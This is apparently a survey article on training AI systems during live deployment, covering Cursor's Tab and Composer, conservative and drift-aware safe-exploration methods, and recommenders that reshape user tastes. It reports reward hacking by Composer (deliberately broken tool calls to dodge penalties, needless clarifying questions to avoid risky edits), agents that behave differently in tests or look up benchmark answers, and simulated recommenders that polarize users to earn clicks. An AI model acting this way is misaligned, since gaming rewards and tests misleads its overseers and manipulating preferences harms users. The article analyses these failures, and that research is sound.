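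Cursor doesn't give the acceptance rate itself. If the old model's rate was 30 percent, users rejected 700 of every 1,000 suggestions. The new model would make 790 suggestions instead of 1,000, and users would reject about 487 of them, 30 percent fewer than before. Cursor also hasn't published how it compared the two models, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from live training rather than from other changes to the new model.

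RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open-source imitation of the method. The team had too few real users to learn from, so a second language model scored the suggestions instead. A small model's average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, above the 6.5 of a model about 20 times its size. But the second model supplied both the training reward and the final test scores, so part of the gain may reflect what that particular model scores highly rather than better suggestions. The experiment shows that the training procedure works, but not how it behaves with real users.

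### Composer: a new version every five hours

Composer learns mostly in simulation, where Cursor gives it coding tasks in copies of real working environments and rewards good solutions. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, research lead for Composer 2, and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which supplied computing infrastructure, explained why Cursor doesn't train Composer on live users alone.

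In simulation, a model can try the same task 16 or 128 times. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, training can reinforce whatever those four did differently. With a real user, the model gets only one attempt, and if it fails, the task may have been hard or the attempt may have been poor. Live training has to average out this uncertainty over very large batches. It also leaves expensive processors idle while the system waits for feedback on the current version. A failed experiment can spoil a user's work, whereas in simulation it only wastes some computing time. Cassano pointed out that people give no feedback on a model they refuse to use, so the model must be good before live training can begin.

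Live training then refines the result. In each round, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe it, Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights, tests the new version and releases it if the results are good. A round takes about five hours. An A/B test of Composer 1.5 gave these results:

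| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Users who send a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

All three changes are in the right direction, but Cursor published no sample size, duration or margin of error. The first two measures also resemble the signals in Composer's reward, so they are stronger evidence that training worked roughly as intended than that the code was better. A commenter on Hacker News suggested that people sometimes accept code because correcting it would be more work, and another proposed checking whether the code survives review and still runs two months later. Those checks would be better measures, but in two months Cursor could release nearly 300 newer versions, and the data would be far from on-policy.

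### The tests before each release

Each new version has to complete a set of tests, including CursorBench, without a significant drop in scores. CursorBench consists of tasks from the working sessions of Cursor's engineers. According to *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the median task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public tests. The report also says the task descriptions are much shorter than in those tests, so the model has to work out what the engineer wanted. Cursor has other tests for ambiguous requests, for questions that need an answer but no edits, and for how the model handles interruptions from the user. It has not listed which of these it requires for the new version it makes every five hours.

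A release every five hours is about 1,750 a year. A rule that blocks only significant drops can let through many small ones. If each version were 0.05 percent worse than the last, no single test would detect the drop, but after 100 versions, or three weeks, the loss would be about 5 percent. Comparing each version with a fixed older one as well as with its predecessor would reveal this loss. A later section covers statistical tests designed for repeated updates.

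The tests can also leak into the training data. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* discloses that the training data for that later model accidentally included an earlier snapshot of the company's code, which gave the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench.

### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Jackson and colleagues report two cases of reward hacking during Composer's live training. In both, Composer learned to take an action that carried no penalty instead of actions that might be penalized.

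The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded every example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks where it would probably fail, which let it avoid the negative reward. Suppose success earns 1 and failure −1. On a task with a 20 percent chance of success, a real attempt earns −0.6 on average, while a discarded example counts as 0. Training therefore makes real attempts less likely and broken calls more likely. Discarding an example had the same effect as silence in Tab's reward, though here nobody intended it. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and counting them as failures. A broken call would then earn −1, which is worse than the −0.6 average for a real attempt.

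In the second case, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it could not lose reward on code it didn't write. The change was harder to spot than the first case because Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward, nothing pushed Composer back toward editing, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilize the share.

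The company has not published the new reward, but one possible correction is to penalize needless questions. Suppose a good edit earns 1, a bad one −2 and a question 0. Editing then has a higher expected reward than asking only if the edit has more than a two-thirds chance of being good. If a needless question earns −0.5 instead, that threshold falls to one half.

The second failure also makes the A/B result harder to interpret. If Composer avoids risky edits, a larger share of its edits will survive, even if it has become less useful. The +2.28 percent figure would be more informative alongside the number of edits Composer made in the test. Once Composer stops editing in some kind of task, it also collects no evidence on how its edits there would do, just as Tab collects none when it stays silent.

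### Do real users expose such behavior sooner?

Cursor accepts that live training gives a model more to exploit, since every step from data collection to reward can contain a loophole. But it argues that reward hacking is more likely to be caught, because real users want their work done and will object, so each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report." In a simulation, the model would just get a higher score.

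There is good evidence for the claim about simulations. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that a model can sometimes tell that it is in an artificial environment and then tries tricks it doesn't use in production. AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), an account of a talk by Cursor's Lee Robinson, reports that agents searched a project's stored history for the finished solution, or looked online for copies of a public test with the answers. This made them seem more skilled than they were. They can't do the same when a real user asks for a new feature, because there is no finished solution to find.

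The two published failures support the rest of the argument less well. Users could object to broken tool calls and needless questions, but the training loop rewarded both behaviors over honest attempts. In the second case, Cursor's staff noticed a falling edit rate on a chart, which they could also have tracked in a simulation. They did similar monitoring during Composer 2's simulated training, where they saw the model leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments and, at another point, using only the terminal. Cursor added rewards to correct such habits.

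Cursor's argument also depends on a condition it states openly, that the reward captures what users want. Reward hacking occurs where it doesn't. Users can complain about what they see, such as a pointless question, but they may not complain for months about a security hole in code that runs correctly. A model might also reduce complaints by changing what users expect of it, which a later section discusses. Cursor hasn't published when either failure began or when someone found it, so readers can't tell whether live use exposed them sooner than simulation would have. Live use does provide complaints that no simulation contains, but someone still has to monitor the right metric to find a failure, and users are affected until then.

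### What remains unpublished

The most important missing figure for exploration is how randomly the two models act. Policy gradients need some randomness, and language models usually have it because they draw each token from a distribution. But training tends to reduce this randomness by moving probability toward whatever has worked. If users' preferences change, this could leave a model unable to discover the new ones.

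For simulated training, Cursor measured Composer 2's average result and its best result over several attempts at the same task. Both improved, which is partial evidence that the model was not merely settling on one familiar solution, since that would mainly raise the average. Cursor has released no such comparison for live training. Cassano declined to describe the reward signal, and the company has not said how many versions failed their tests or how often it had to withdraw one after release.

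### Live training elsewhere in 2026

Few other companies have described anything similar. *RL in Real Life*, by the investment firm Greylock, names Cognition, another maker of coding tools, alongside Cursor as an early user of live training on accepted suggestions. A different conference talk (AI Engineer, 2026) places companies on a scale by how often they update their models, from a single round of training on old logs, to daily rounds, to updates between one request and the next. Many were still at the first stage, and some were beginning to update models while serving customers.

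Much of the research also uses stored data. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) presents a way to learn from the message a user sends after an unsatisfactory answer, and tests it on logged conversations. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trains on a fixed set of conversations and predicts major gains from a live training loop, but doesn't test one. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that most real interactions produce no score, which is a practical obstacle. Tab is unusual in getting a clear yes or no within seconds.

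Cursor's later announcements emphasize simulation more. *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes the model's improvement to larger-scale training, more complex simulated environments and new learning methods. Cursor and SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of developers working with agents, and then on difficult problems in constructed environments. The Grok 4.5 announcement doesn't describe live updates, and neither does Cursor's description of the newer Grok 4.7, whose training focused on problems that take many hours. Robinson's talk describes a less direct use of live feedback, in which complaints and A/B tests help the company decide which tests and practice tasks to build next.

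That is close to what Brown (2026) recommends. Brown thinks reinforcement learning directly in production doesn't really work outside narrow settings, and that companies should instead turn records of real use into simulated tasks. Tab and Composer 1.5 are evidence that training in production can work, though both had the advantage of fast feedback. Tab gets it almost immediately, and Composer's users typically responded within an hour. An agent that works alone for many hours is judged only once, at the end, so each round of live training has to take longer. Cursor expects these judgments to be clearer, because users will be evaluating a finished piece of work, but there will be far fewer of them to learn from before the next release.

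## Guarantees measured against the existing system

In Cursor's release tests, a new version has to do at least as well as the existing one. Research on safe exploration also uses the existing system as its standard, calling it the baseline policy, and tries to prove limits on how far a learning system can fall below it. Most of the proofs assume that conditions stay the same, and those that allow for drift usually assume something about its speed or shape.

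### A budget for exploration

One way to limit the cost of exploration is to set a floor under the system's running total. Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, require the total expected reward at every moment to be at least $(1-a)$ times what the baseline policy would have earned. If $r_i$ is the expected reward of the system's action on visit $i$, and $b_i$ that of the baseline's action, the rule is

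$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i \ge (1-a)\sum_{i=1}^{t} b_i \quad \text{for every } t.$$

The company chooses $a$, the share of the baseline's reward that it is willing to risk.

Suppose the baseline gets 0.5 plays per visit and $a$ is 0.1, so the floor rises by 0.45 per visit. Each visit left to the baseline adds 0.05 plays more than the floor requires, and this surplus accumulates. Without any data on a new video, the system has to allow for nobody playing it, so one showing uses up the surplus from nine baseline visits. After 900 baseline visits, the system can show the new video 100 times. Even if nobody plays it, the system will have 450 plays from 1,000 visits, exactly 90 percent of the baseline's 500.

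Exploration becomes cheaper as data on the new video come in:

| Lowest plausible play rate of the new video | Budget used per showing | Baseline visits needed to pay for it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 9 |
| 0.30 | 0.15 | 3 |
| 0.40 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 0.45 or more | 0 | 0 |

Good results also reduce the loss the system must assume for past showings. If it first assumed a loss of 0.45 plays for each of 100 showings and the lowest plausible play rate then rises to 0.30, the assumed loss falls to 0.15 plays per showing, and the total falls from 45 plays to 15. The 30-play reduction allows 200 more showings at the new assumed loss.

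On every visit, the algorithm that Kazerouni and colleagues propose finds the action that an upper confidence bound method would take, then calculates the lowest total reward consistent with the data if it took that action. If this total is above the floor, it takes the action. Otherwise, it takes the baseline's action. Kazerouni and colleagues prove that the number of visits on which their algorithm takes the baseline's action has an upper limit that doesn't depend on how long the system runs. The limit is larger when $a$ is small, since the budget then builds up slowly.

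In practice, the algorithm can send visits to the baseline for a very long time before it explores. In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) found in a simulation that the main cause was overly pessimistic lower bounds, not the floor itself. A version that could check the rule exactly lost hardly more than a system with no floor. Their improved algorithm estimates its past total from the rewards it has received, which gives a tighter bound. With 25 features, the original margin of error would be roughly five times as wide. They also consider checking the rule only at intervals, such as every few days, which leaves more room for exploration in between.

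### A limit at every step

Like a regret bound, a minimum on the total reward so far doesn't protect individual visitors. In *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020) apply the limit to each visit, so the expected reward of every action has to be at least $(1-a)$ times that of the baseline's action. A surplus from earlier visits can't make up for a shortfall in a later one.

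When there is too little data to show that a new action is safe, the algorithm can still explore by combining the baseline's action with a small random component. For example, a page that shows one video could show the usual video with probability 0.9 and an unknown one with probability 0.1. If the usual video's expected reward is 0.5, the page's expected reward is at least 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, even if nobody ever plays the unknown video.

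The lottery explores as often as the running-total rule does at first, in one showing out of ten, but spreads the risk evenly. The protection applies only before the draw, and one visitor in ten still gets the unknown video. Moradipari and colleagues prove that the number of times their algorithm falls back on these cautious actions grows only logarithmically with time, so the stricter limit need not slow learning much in the long run.

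### How drift makes both limits unreliable

These proofs allow the baseline's action to vary from visit to visit, and Kazerouni and colleagues also let the visitors and the available items change. But the proofs require the rule that links features to rewards to stay fixed. In their basic versions, both algorithms also assume the baseline's expected reward is known from past data. Drift can make both that reward figure and what the algorithms have learned about the rule out of date.

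Suppose the company has recorded a play rate of 0.50 for the baseline, but the true rate has risen to 0.60. The floor should now be 0.54, but the system still uses 0.45. It could keep showing a video with a play rate of 0.47 without recording a violation. If the baseline's rate has instead fallen to 0.40, the system would reject a video with a play rate of 0.42, even though it is now better than the baseline.

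Stale data on the new video affect the two limits differently. Suppose the video had a play rate of 0.55 over 10,000 showings and then drops to 0.30, while the baseline stays at 0.50. The limit at every step is violated immediately, because 0.30 is below 0.45. But the video's average over all its showings stays above 0.45 for another 6,667 showings, so a system that relies on that average will detect the problem late. The running total stays above its floor throughout this period, which makes it the more robust limit in this case, but only because the surplus from the earlier months offsets the later losses.

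Both algorithms have versions that estimate the baseline's reward during the run, but these also assume a fixed rule. Once the system rarely uses the baseline, it collects little data on it, so the baseline becomes a neglected option like the concert video. A service could keep a small share of visits on the old policy to measure its current value. This is a form of exploration, and it loses some reward if the new policy is better.

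*Prudent-Banker* (2026) drops the assumption of fixed rewards and uses adversarial bandits, where rewards can change in any way. It aims to keep the total loss against the baseline below a constant while still competing with the best strategy in hindsight. By contrast, the running-total rule with $a$ at 0.1 would let the system in the example lose 50,000 plays against the baseline in a million visits, and the permitted loss keeps growing. Earlier results cited in the paper show that if the baseline always takes the same action, a constant limit on the loss against it generally means that regret against other actions can grow in proportion to time. The two goals no longer conflict if the baseline itself explores a little, giving every action some probability.

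### Estimating a policy's value while the audience changes

Companies often check a new policy on logged data and then replace the old one all at once. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) adds a formal guarantee to this practice with its Safe Exploration Algorithm. The algorithm uses importance sampling to estimate the value of both policies from the log and puts a confidence interval around each estimate. The new policy goes live only when its lower bound is at least as high as the old policy's upper bound.

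This test assumes that nothing changes. The same three researchers had already shown what drift does to the estimates in *When People Change their Mind* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2019). If a policy's value can change by at most $k$ per visit, an importance sampling estimate that averages over $t$ visits can differ from the current value by as much as

$$\frac{k(t-1)}{2}.$$

If $k$ is one millionth, the error can reach 0.05 after 100,000 visits and 0.2 after 400,000. The confidence interval keeps narrowing even as the estimate becomes more outdated.

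If the estimate uses only the last $w$ visits, $w$ replaces $t$ in the formula and the possible error from drift stops growing, but a shorter window increases the random error. If each weighted record has a variance of 1, a window of about $(2/k^2)^{1/3}$ visits minimizes the average squared error. That is 12,600 visits when $k$ is one millionth, which gives a possible error from drift of 0.006 and a standard error of 0.009. The best window for a learning algorithm at this speed of drift was similar, at 10,000 rounds. Jagerman and colleagues also test estimators that gradually discount old records, and a method that adjusts the window or the discount as data arrive.

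### SPIN: forecasting both policies

A recent window still describes the past, although the new policy will run in the future. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, therefore forecast how both policies will perform. Their method, SPIN, aims to ensure that the policy it chooses is at least as good as the existing one in a future period, with a probability of, for example, 95 percent. It repeats these steps:

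1. Run the current policy, and divide the records into a training set and a test set.
2. For each past period, use importance sampling to estimate what a possible new policy would have earned.
3. Fit a trend to these estimates and extend it into the future, with a confidence interval.
4. Using the training set, search for the policy whose forecast has the highest lower bound.
5. Using the test set, forecast this candidate and the existing policy. Switch only if the candidate's lower bound is above the existing policy's upper bound.

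For example, suppose a new policy would have earned 0.70, 0.66, 0.62 and 0.58 plays per visit in the past four months, and the old policy would have earned 0.60 in each. The new policy's average is 0.64, so it looks better in a test that assumes no drift. But a straight line through its four figures predicts 0.54 for next month, below the old policy's 0.60. The test that assumes no drift is the special case of SPIN in which the trend must be a horizontal line. SPIN normally models the trend as a combination of sine and cosine waves, which can follow seasonal patterns.

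The intervals come from the wild bootstrap. It reverses the sign of each difference between an estimate and the fitted trend with a probability of one half, adds the differences back to the trend and makes a new forecast. Repeating this hundreds of times shows how much the forecast could vary by chance. The method suits logged data because it allows some periods to be much noisier than others, which often happens when different policies collected the data.

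Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated recommender with a user whose interest in each product rose and fell seasonally. The existing policy was nearly the best for the starting conditions. They set a target of at most 5 percent failures and averaged the results over 1,000 combinations of settings instead of reporting only the best. The table compares SPIN with a similar test that assumed no drift. Gain is the improvement over the existing policy on the study's normalized scale.

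| Drift | Failures, test assuming no drift | Failures, SPIN | Gain, test assuming no drift | Gain, SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Slow | 19.8% | 4.7% | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Medium | 15.3% | 6.4% | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Fast | 11.9% | 6.6% | 0.07 | 0.18 |

SPIN came close to its target but missed it at the two higher speeds. The proof guarantees the stated coverage only as the number of past periods grows without limit, and the experiment deliberately included trend models that could not match the true pattern. Removing the safety test while keeping the forecasts raised failures to about 40 percent under drift.

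When nothing changed, SPIN gained less than the simpler test, because allowing for possible trends widens the intervals. Under drift, SPIN was safer and gained more. In a second simulation, of a diabetes patient whose response to insulin varied, the two methods gained about the same, but only SPIN stayed near the failure target.

A failure here means that the system replaced the old policy with a worse one. Keeping the old policy always counts as safe, so the failure rate among replacements can be much higher than 5 percent. If only one test in ten leads to a replacement, a 5 percent limit over all tests would allow half of the replacements to be worse than the policies they replaced. The guarantee also doesn't limit how much worse they can be.

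### Why slow drift was the most deceptive

The test that assumed no drift failed most often when drift was slowest. Chandak and colleagues attribute this to the width of its confidence intervals. Fast drift makes rewards fluctuate a lot, so the intervals are wide and the system usually keeps the old policy. Slow drift leaves narrow intervals around averages that are out of date.

Suppose the new policy's average lead over the old one is 0.04 in the log, but that lead has since disappeared. The new policy would pass the test under slow drift, where the margin of error might be 0.03, but fail under fast drift, where the margin might be 0.08.

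There were no failures in the fixed setting, so the failure rate must fall again as drift approaches zero. It therefore peaks at some drift speed below the medium one, possibly slower than any the researchers tried. A test designed for fixed conditions may not be good enough for a company even if its users' tastes change slowly.

### The guarantee itself depends on exploration

SPIN relies on importance sampling, so it requires every past policy to have given every action a probability above some fixed minimum. Each accepted policy collects the data for the next test, so Chandak and colleagues reward candidate policies for keeping their choices varied. If a company stopped exploring to protect its users, it would soon be unable to test whether a change was safe.

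If this exploration gives each of 100 products a minimum probability of 0.1 percent, maintaining that minimum takes up 10 percent of recommendations. With 1,000 products, the same minimum would make every recommendation random. A large service would need a much lower minimum, which would widen the confidence intervals. SPIN also assumes a fixed set of actions, so a service whose items change would have to collect data on new items before using the test on a policy that recommends them.

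Other methods share SPIN's need for exploration. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023), which extends the running-total rule to full reinforcement learning, notes that any method for safely improving on a baseline using only the baseline's logs needs that baseline to explore enough.

### When the trend breaks

SPIN also assumes that each policy's performance changes smoothly and follows a pattern that continues into the future. This rules out sudden jumps, such as the concert's rise after the band won a prize. Without some assumption about how performance changes, past data can't put a bound on future performance.

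In full reinforcement learning, a policy's value could change a lot between episodes even if the environment changes slowly. Suppose each reward is at most 1 and is discounted by 1 percent for each step of delay, so the highest possible total is 100. By Chandak and colleagues' formula, a total shift of only 0.001 in the probabilities of moving between situations could then change the policy's value by up to 9.9 from one episode to the next. Because assuming slow change in the environment isn't enough, they assume directly that the policy's performance changes smoothly.

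Drift also has to be exogenous. If a recommender's choices change what users want (discussed in the next section), a trend estimated under the old policy may not continue under the new one.

Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, criticize the forecasting approach on which SPIN builds. Dividing the log into many periods leaves little data in each, and extending a trend based only on the period's number can cause large errors. They instead use records that share a calendar feature with the future date. To estimate how a music policy will perform next weekend, their method counts each past weekend record 3.5 times, because weekends make up two sevenths of all days. A separate model of rewards then corrects for other differences between past and future weekends.

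A narrower feature makes the matched days more similar but leaves fewer of them. Saturdays in December are about 1 day in 84, so each record would count about 84 times. Shimizu and colleagues found this approach considerably more accurate than existing methods on synthetic and real recommendation data. But it also depends on exploration by the old policy and helps only with patterns that repeat. It estimates future value but does not include a safety test like SPIN's.

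### How risk adds up over updates

SPIN's 5 percent limit applies to each decision, so the risk accumulates as in the earlier example of daily updates. Over 100 updates, the company can expect up to five releases that are worse than the old policy. If the tests were independent and each had the full 5 percent chance of approving a worse policy, the chance of at least one bad release would be 99.4 percent. The Safe Exploration Algorithm has a similar limitation because its theorem covers any single moment rather than the whole run.

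Reusing data weakens the protection further. Ideally, each test would use records that no earlier test has used, but this would leave very little data for each, so SPIN reuses data from earlier tests. Chandak and colleagues report that the resulting error can be negligible compared with the error from ignoring drift.

A system can limit the total risk by making each test stricter than the last, for example by allowing update number $j$ an error rate of $0.05/(j(j+1))$. These rates add up to 5 percent over an unlimited number of updates. The first test may wrongly pass a worse policy 2.5 percent of the time, and the hundredth only 0.0005 percent. With the usual error bounds, the hundredth test needs about three times as much data as the first.

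Drift makes this hard because old data do not help much. In the earlier example, the best window was 12,600 visits. Tripling it would triple the possible error from drift, so the stricter test would give more certainty about conditions that no longer hold. More traffic would help if drift depends on time rather than on the number of visits, because more records would then arrive before conditions change.

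*When May a Bandit Leave Its Anchor?* (Gulati, Wang and Au, 2026) limits a different risk over a whole run without dividing it among separate tests. The system starts with a trusted form of Thompson sampling that uses all past data. It may give extra weight to recent data on an option only after strong evidence that the option's reward rate has changed.

The evidence measure, called an e-process, compares how well the data fit a single change in rate at an unknown time with how well they fit a constant rate. If nothing has changed, the measure behaves like the wealth of a gambler who makes only fair bets. Such a gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20. To limit the overall chance of a false alarm to 5 percent across five options, the system requires the evidence for an option to reach 100.

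Suppose an option succeeded in 8 of its first 10 showings but only 2 of the next 10. These results are about 16 times as probable if the success rate changed after the tenth showing as if it stayed the same. With 16 successes in the first 20 showings and 4 in the next 20, the ratio rises to about 546. The e-process gives less weight to such figures because it accounts for many possible times for the change.

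In 1,820 simulated settings without change, the system allowed the use of recent data for only one option in total. Under drift, compared with a version that could use recent data immediately, its regret was 28 percent lower in one large set of simulations and 8 percent higher in another, which was based on scenarios from earlier research.

The proof covers only false alarms in a setting that does not change, averaged over a range of possible reward rates. It does not cover the system's performance after a real change. Gulati and colleagues also point out that the system never forces exploration, so it may not collect enough data on a changed option to detect the change.

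### Safe choices that expire

*Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) uses a known maximum speed of change more directly. Its method, TVSafeOpt, keeps a list of settings that satisfy every safety limit and reduces each one's safety margin over time. If a machine setting's margin is at least 0.30 now and can fall by at most 0.05 per step, then without new data on it or similar settings, it can stay on the list for five more steps before the system has to treat it as unsafe. Exploration therefore serves both to find better settings and to renew the evidence that the ones in use are safe.

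If the assumed speed limits are correct, every setting on the list is safe at all times, with a probability the designer chooses. The method also needs some safe settings to start with and assumes that similar settings have similar effects. The list can become empty, either because no safe setting exists or because the evidence is too old. The algorithm then stops, which is acceptable for some machines but rarely practical for a recommender, because it has to show something.

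In a simulation of a gas compressor station, TVSafeOpt's list had 74 percent fewer unsafe settings than the list from a similar older method that ignored time. But it covered 40 percent less of the truly safe range, and cumulative regret was 75 percent higher. In a simpler example with slower changes, though, regret was 77 percent lower than with the older method. The maximum speed of change is hard to know in practice. One version of TVSafeOpt runs without this figure, but the safety proof depends on it.

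*Bandits for Efficient Experimentation* (2026) presents Dri-MED, an algorithm that satisfies a safety constraint while the contexts drift. It uses a baseline policy instead of the known safe action that earlier work assumed. The analysis treats the drift as a change in how noisy the feedback is. This is easier to handle than a change in what people want, which can turn a good action into a bad one.

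### Constraints that change

Some safety limits concern something other than reward, such as the share of recommendations that contain offensive material. In constrained reinforcement learning, the system maximizes reward while keeping such costs below set limits. Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints*, let both rewards and costs change from episode to episode. Over $T$ episodes, both the regret and the total violation of the limits are of the order of

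$$\sqrt{T} + C,$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Here $C$ measures how far conditions were from a fixed reference point, added up over all episodes. Their algorithm does not need to know $C$ in advance.

This measure is quite different from the variation budget $V$ in the earlier theory. Suppose one reward rises by 0.1 halfway through a million episodes and stays there. $V$ counts the change once, so it is 0.1. But the distances from the reference point add up to at least 50,000 whichever point we choose, so $C$ is 50,000. The guarantee is useful for brief disruptions that end with a return to normal conditions. After a lasting change, or under steady drift, $C$ grows in proportion to time and the average violation need not shrink.

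An older impossibility result, which Stradi and colleagues cite, shows that when constraints can change arbitrarily, no algorithm can always keep both regret and constraint violations growing more slowly than time. The benchmark is the best fixed policy that satisfies the constraints on average.

Under a stricter measure of violations, good periods don't offset bad ones. If the limit on offensive recommendations is 1 percent, a week at 0 percent doesn't make up for a week at 2 percent. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) extends its algorithm to this measure by changing the penalty that enforces the limit. The penalty grows whenever the estimated violation is positive, and good episodes don't reduce it.

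Neural networks can also forget how to act safely in old conditions while learning new ones. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated robots that had to obey a speed limit while losing and regaining legs, and with a robot arm that had to avoid tipping over a coffee mug. Existing methods generally could not both stay within the limits and retain earlier skills. Penalizing changes to the network's most important weights helped only partly. The system was told when each change occurred, which made the tests easier than real drift, and it had to be safe only on average.

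This complicates the advice to discard old data. A recommender that discards last December's results adapts faster in spring, but during the next holiday season it may have to relearn which recommendations cause complaints.

A system may also adapt too slowly to stay safe, even if it knows what is changing. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) describes LILAC+, a method that forecasts how conditions will change and compares how fast the system must adapt with how fast it can. If the required speed is higher, the method tightens the safety limits before the change arrives. It also spreads the remaining allowance for unsafe outcomes over the time left, permitting less when it forecasts high risk. For example, an allowance of 10 over 1,000 steps would permit an average of 0.01 per step. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety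 Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) develops the same idea, that a future situation can be unsafe simply because the system can't adapt to it in time.

In simulated highway merging, LILAC+ had fewer violations than methods with fixed limits or no limits, and its reward was still competitive. Its protection depends on accurate forecasts, a bound on how much conditions change, and at least one safe action remaining available. A baseline policy would normally provide that action, but the baseline can also become unsafe as conditions change.

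## When the recommender itself changes what users want

Most guarantees that allow for drift assume the system doesn't cause it. But people can develop a taste for what they often see, so a recommender may cause some of the drift it has to track. If its reward covers weeks or months of behavior, it can increase that reward by serving people's tastes better, or by shifting those tastes toward something easier to serve.

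### A taste that pays for itself

Suppose a video service can show a visitor either cooking videos or celebrity gossip. The visitor plays half of the cooking videos they are shown. At first they play 30 percent of the gossip videos, but each one they are shown raises that rate by 2 percentage points, up to 80 percent.

A system that optimizes only for the next play shows cooking. Showing gossip instead gets 1.1 fewer plays over the first ten videos, does as well as cooking on the eleventh, and has caught up in total plays after 21. Over 100 visits, gossip gets 73.5 plays and cooking gets 50, so a system rewarded for total plays over that period does better by showing gossip, although the visitor started out preferring cooking.

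Exploration can reveal this even if nobody intends it to. Suppose the service chooses at random on 10 percent of visits, so gossip appears on 5 percent. Among a million people with 100 visits each, about 28,000 will see at least ten gossip videos by chance, and their play rate for gossip will have reached 50 percent or more. An algorithm that learns from these logs to maximize long-term plays can learn that showing gossip early leads to more plays later, even if it doesn't model taste.

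Exploration can also change a user's taste for gossip directly. If the system shows gossip on 5 percent of visits, the average person sees ten gossip videos in 200 visits. If the taste doesn't fade between those videos, gossip then does as well as cooking, and even a system that optimizes only for the current visit will soon switch to it.

The usual measure of regret under drift barely reflects the problem. From the eleventh gossip video on, gossip is the best option at each moment, so a system that always shows gossip has a total regret of 1.1 plays, however long it runs.

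### Short-sighted systems that learn to invest

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests whether a system trained only on immediate results ignores such opportunities, as one might expect. It uses a simple game in which the learner either cooperates or defects in each round. Defecting earns the learner half a point more in the current round but lowers its score in the next round by a full point, so a learner that maximizes only its current score should defect.

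Simple learners defected, but large populations often ended up cooperating under population-based training. This method trains many copies of a learner and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each copy still tried to maximize its current reward, but the selection favored copies that were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation.

Ordinary epsilon-greedy exploration sometimes had the same effect. In 10 of 30 runs, a learner that explored 10 percent of the time kept cooperating in most rounds. Because it usually repeated its last action, it mostly compared steady cooperation, which earns 0 per round, with steady defection, which earns −0.5. It therefore credited cooperation with the benefits of having cooperated in the round before. This happened only when the researchers gave the learner a particular starting state and one artificial memory, so the experiment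 doesn't show how common the problem is.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article to one type of user increased that type's interest in similar articles. Users also became more likely to return if the top article interested them. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict clicks, both with and without population-based training.

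With population-based training, predictions became accurate sooner than with ordinary training, but users' interests shifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically dominated the site. At equal accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60 percent.

### Polarize first, satisfy later

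In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) gave the system a reward that explicitly covered the future. They use "user tampering" to mean that a system exploits its influence on people's preferences to earn more reward. Testing for it involves comparing the system's policy with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations did not affect preferences.

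In one simulation, a recommender suggested 30 articles to each of five users, who ranged from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. Each article came from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and the recommender earned a reward of 1 for each click. The strongly left-wing user initially clicked on 40 percent of left-wing articles and 10 percent of the others. On average, each article from the opposing side made a partisan user more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75 percent.

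The system used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-term reward of each action. With left-wing users, it used roughly the first quarter of its recommendations to learn what they liked. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, and in the second half it showed them left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and gave the centrist mainly centrist articles. It followed the same strategy with four users it had not been trained on.

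Showing the strong left-wing user right-wing articles first can increase total clicks. If each right-wing article multiplied the user's click rate on left-wing articles by 1.1, seven of them would raise it from 40 percent to the limit. Those seven would get 0.7 clicks on average and the remaining 23 recommendations would get 17.3, for a total of 18, compared with 12 from showing only left-wing articles.

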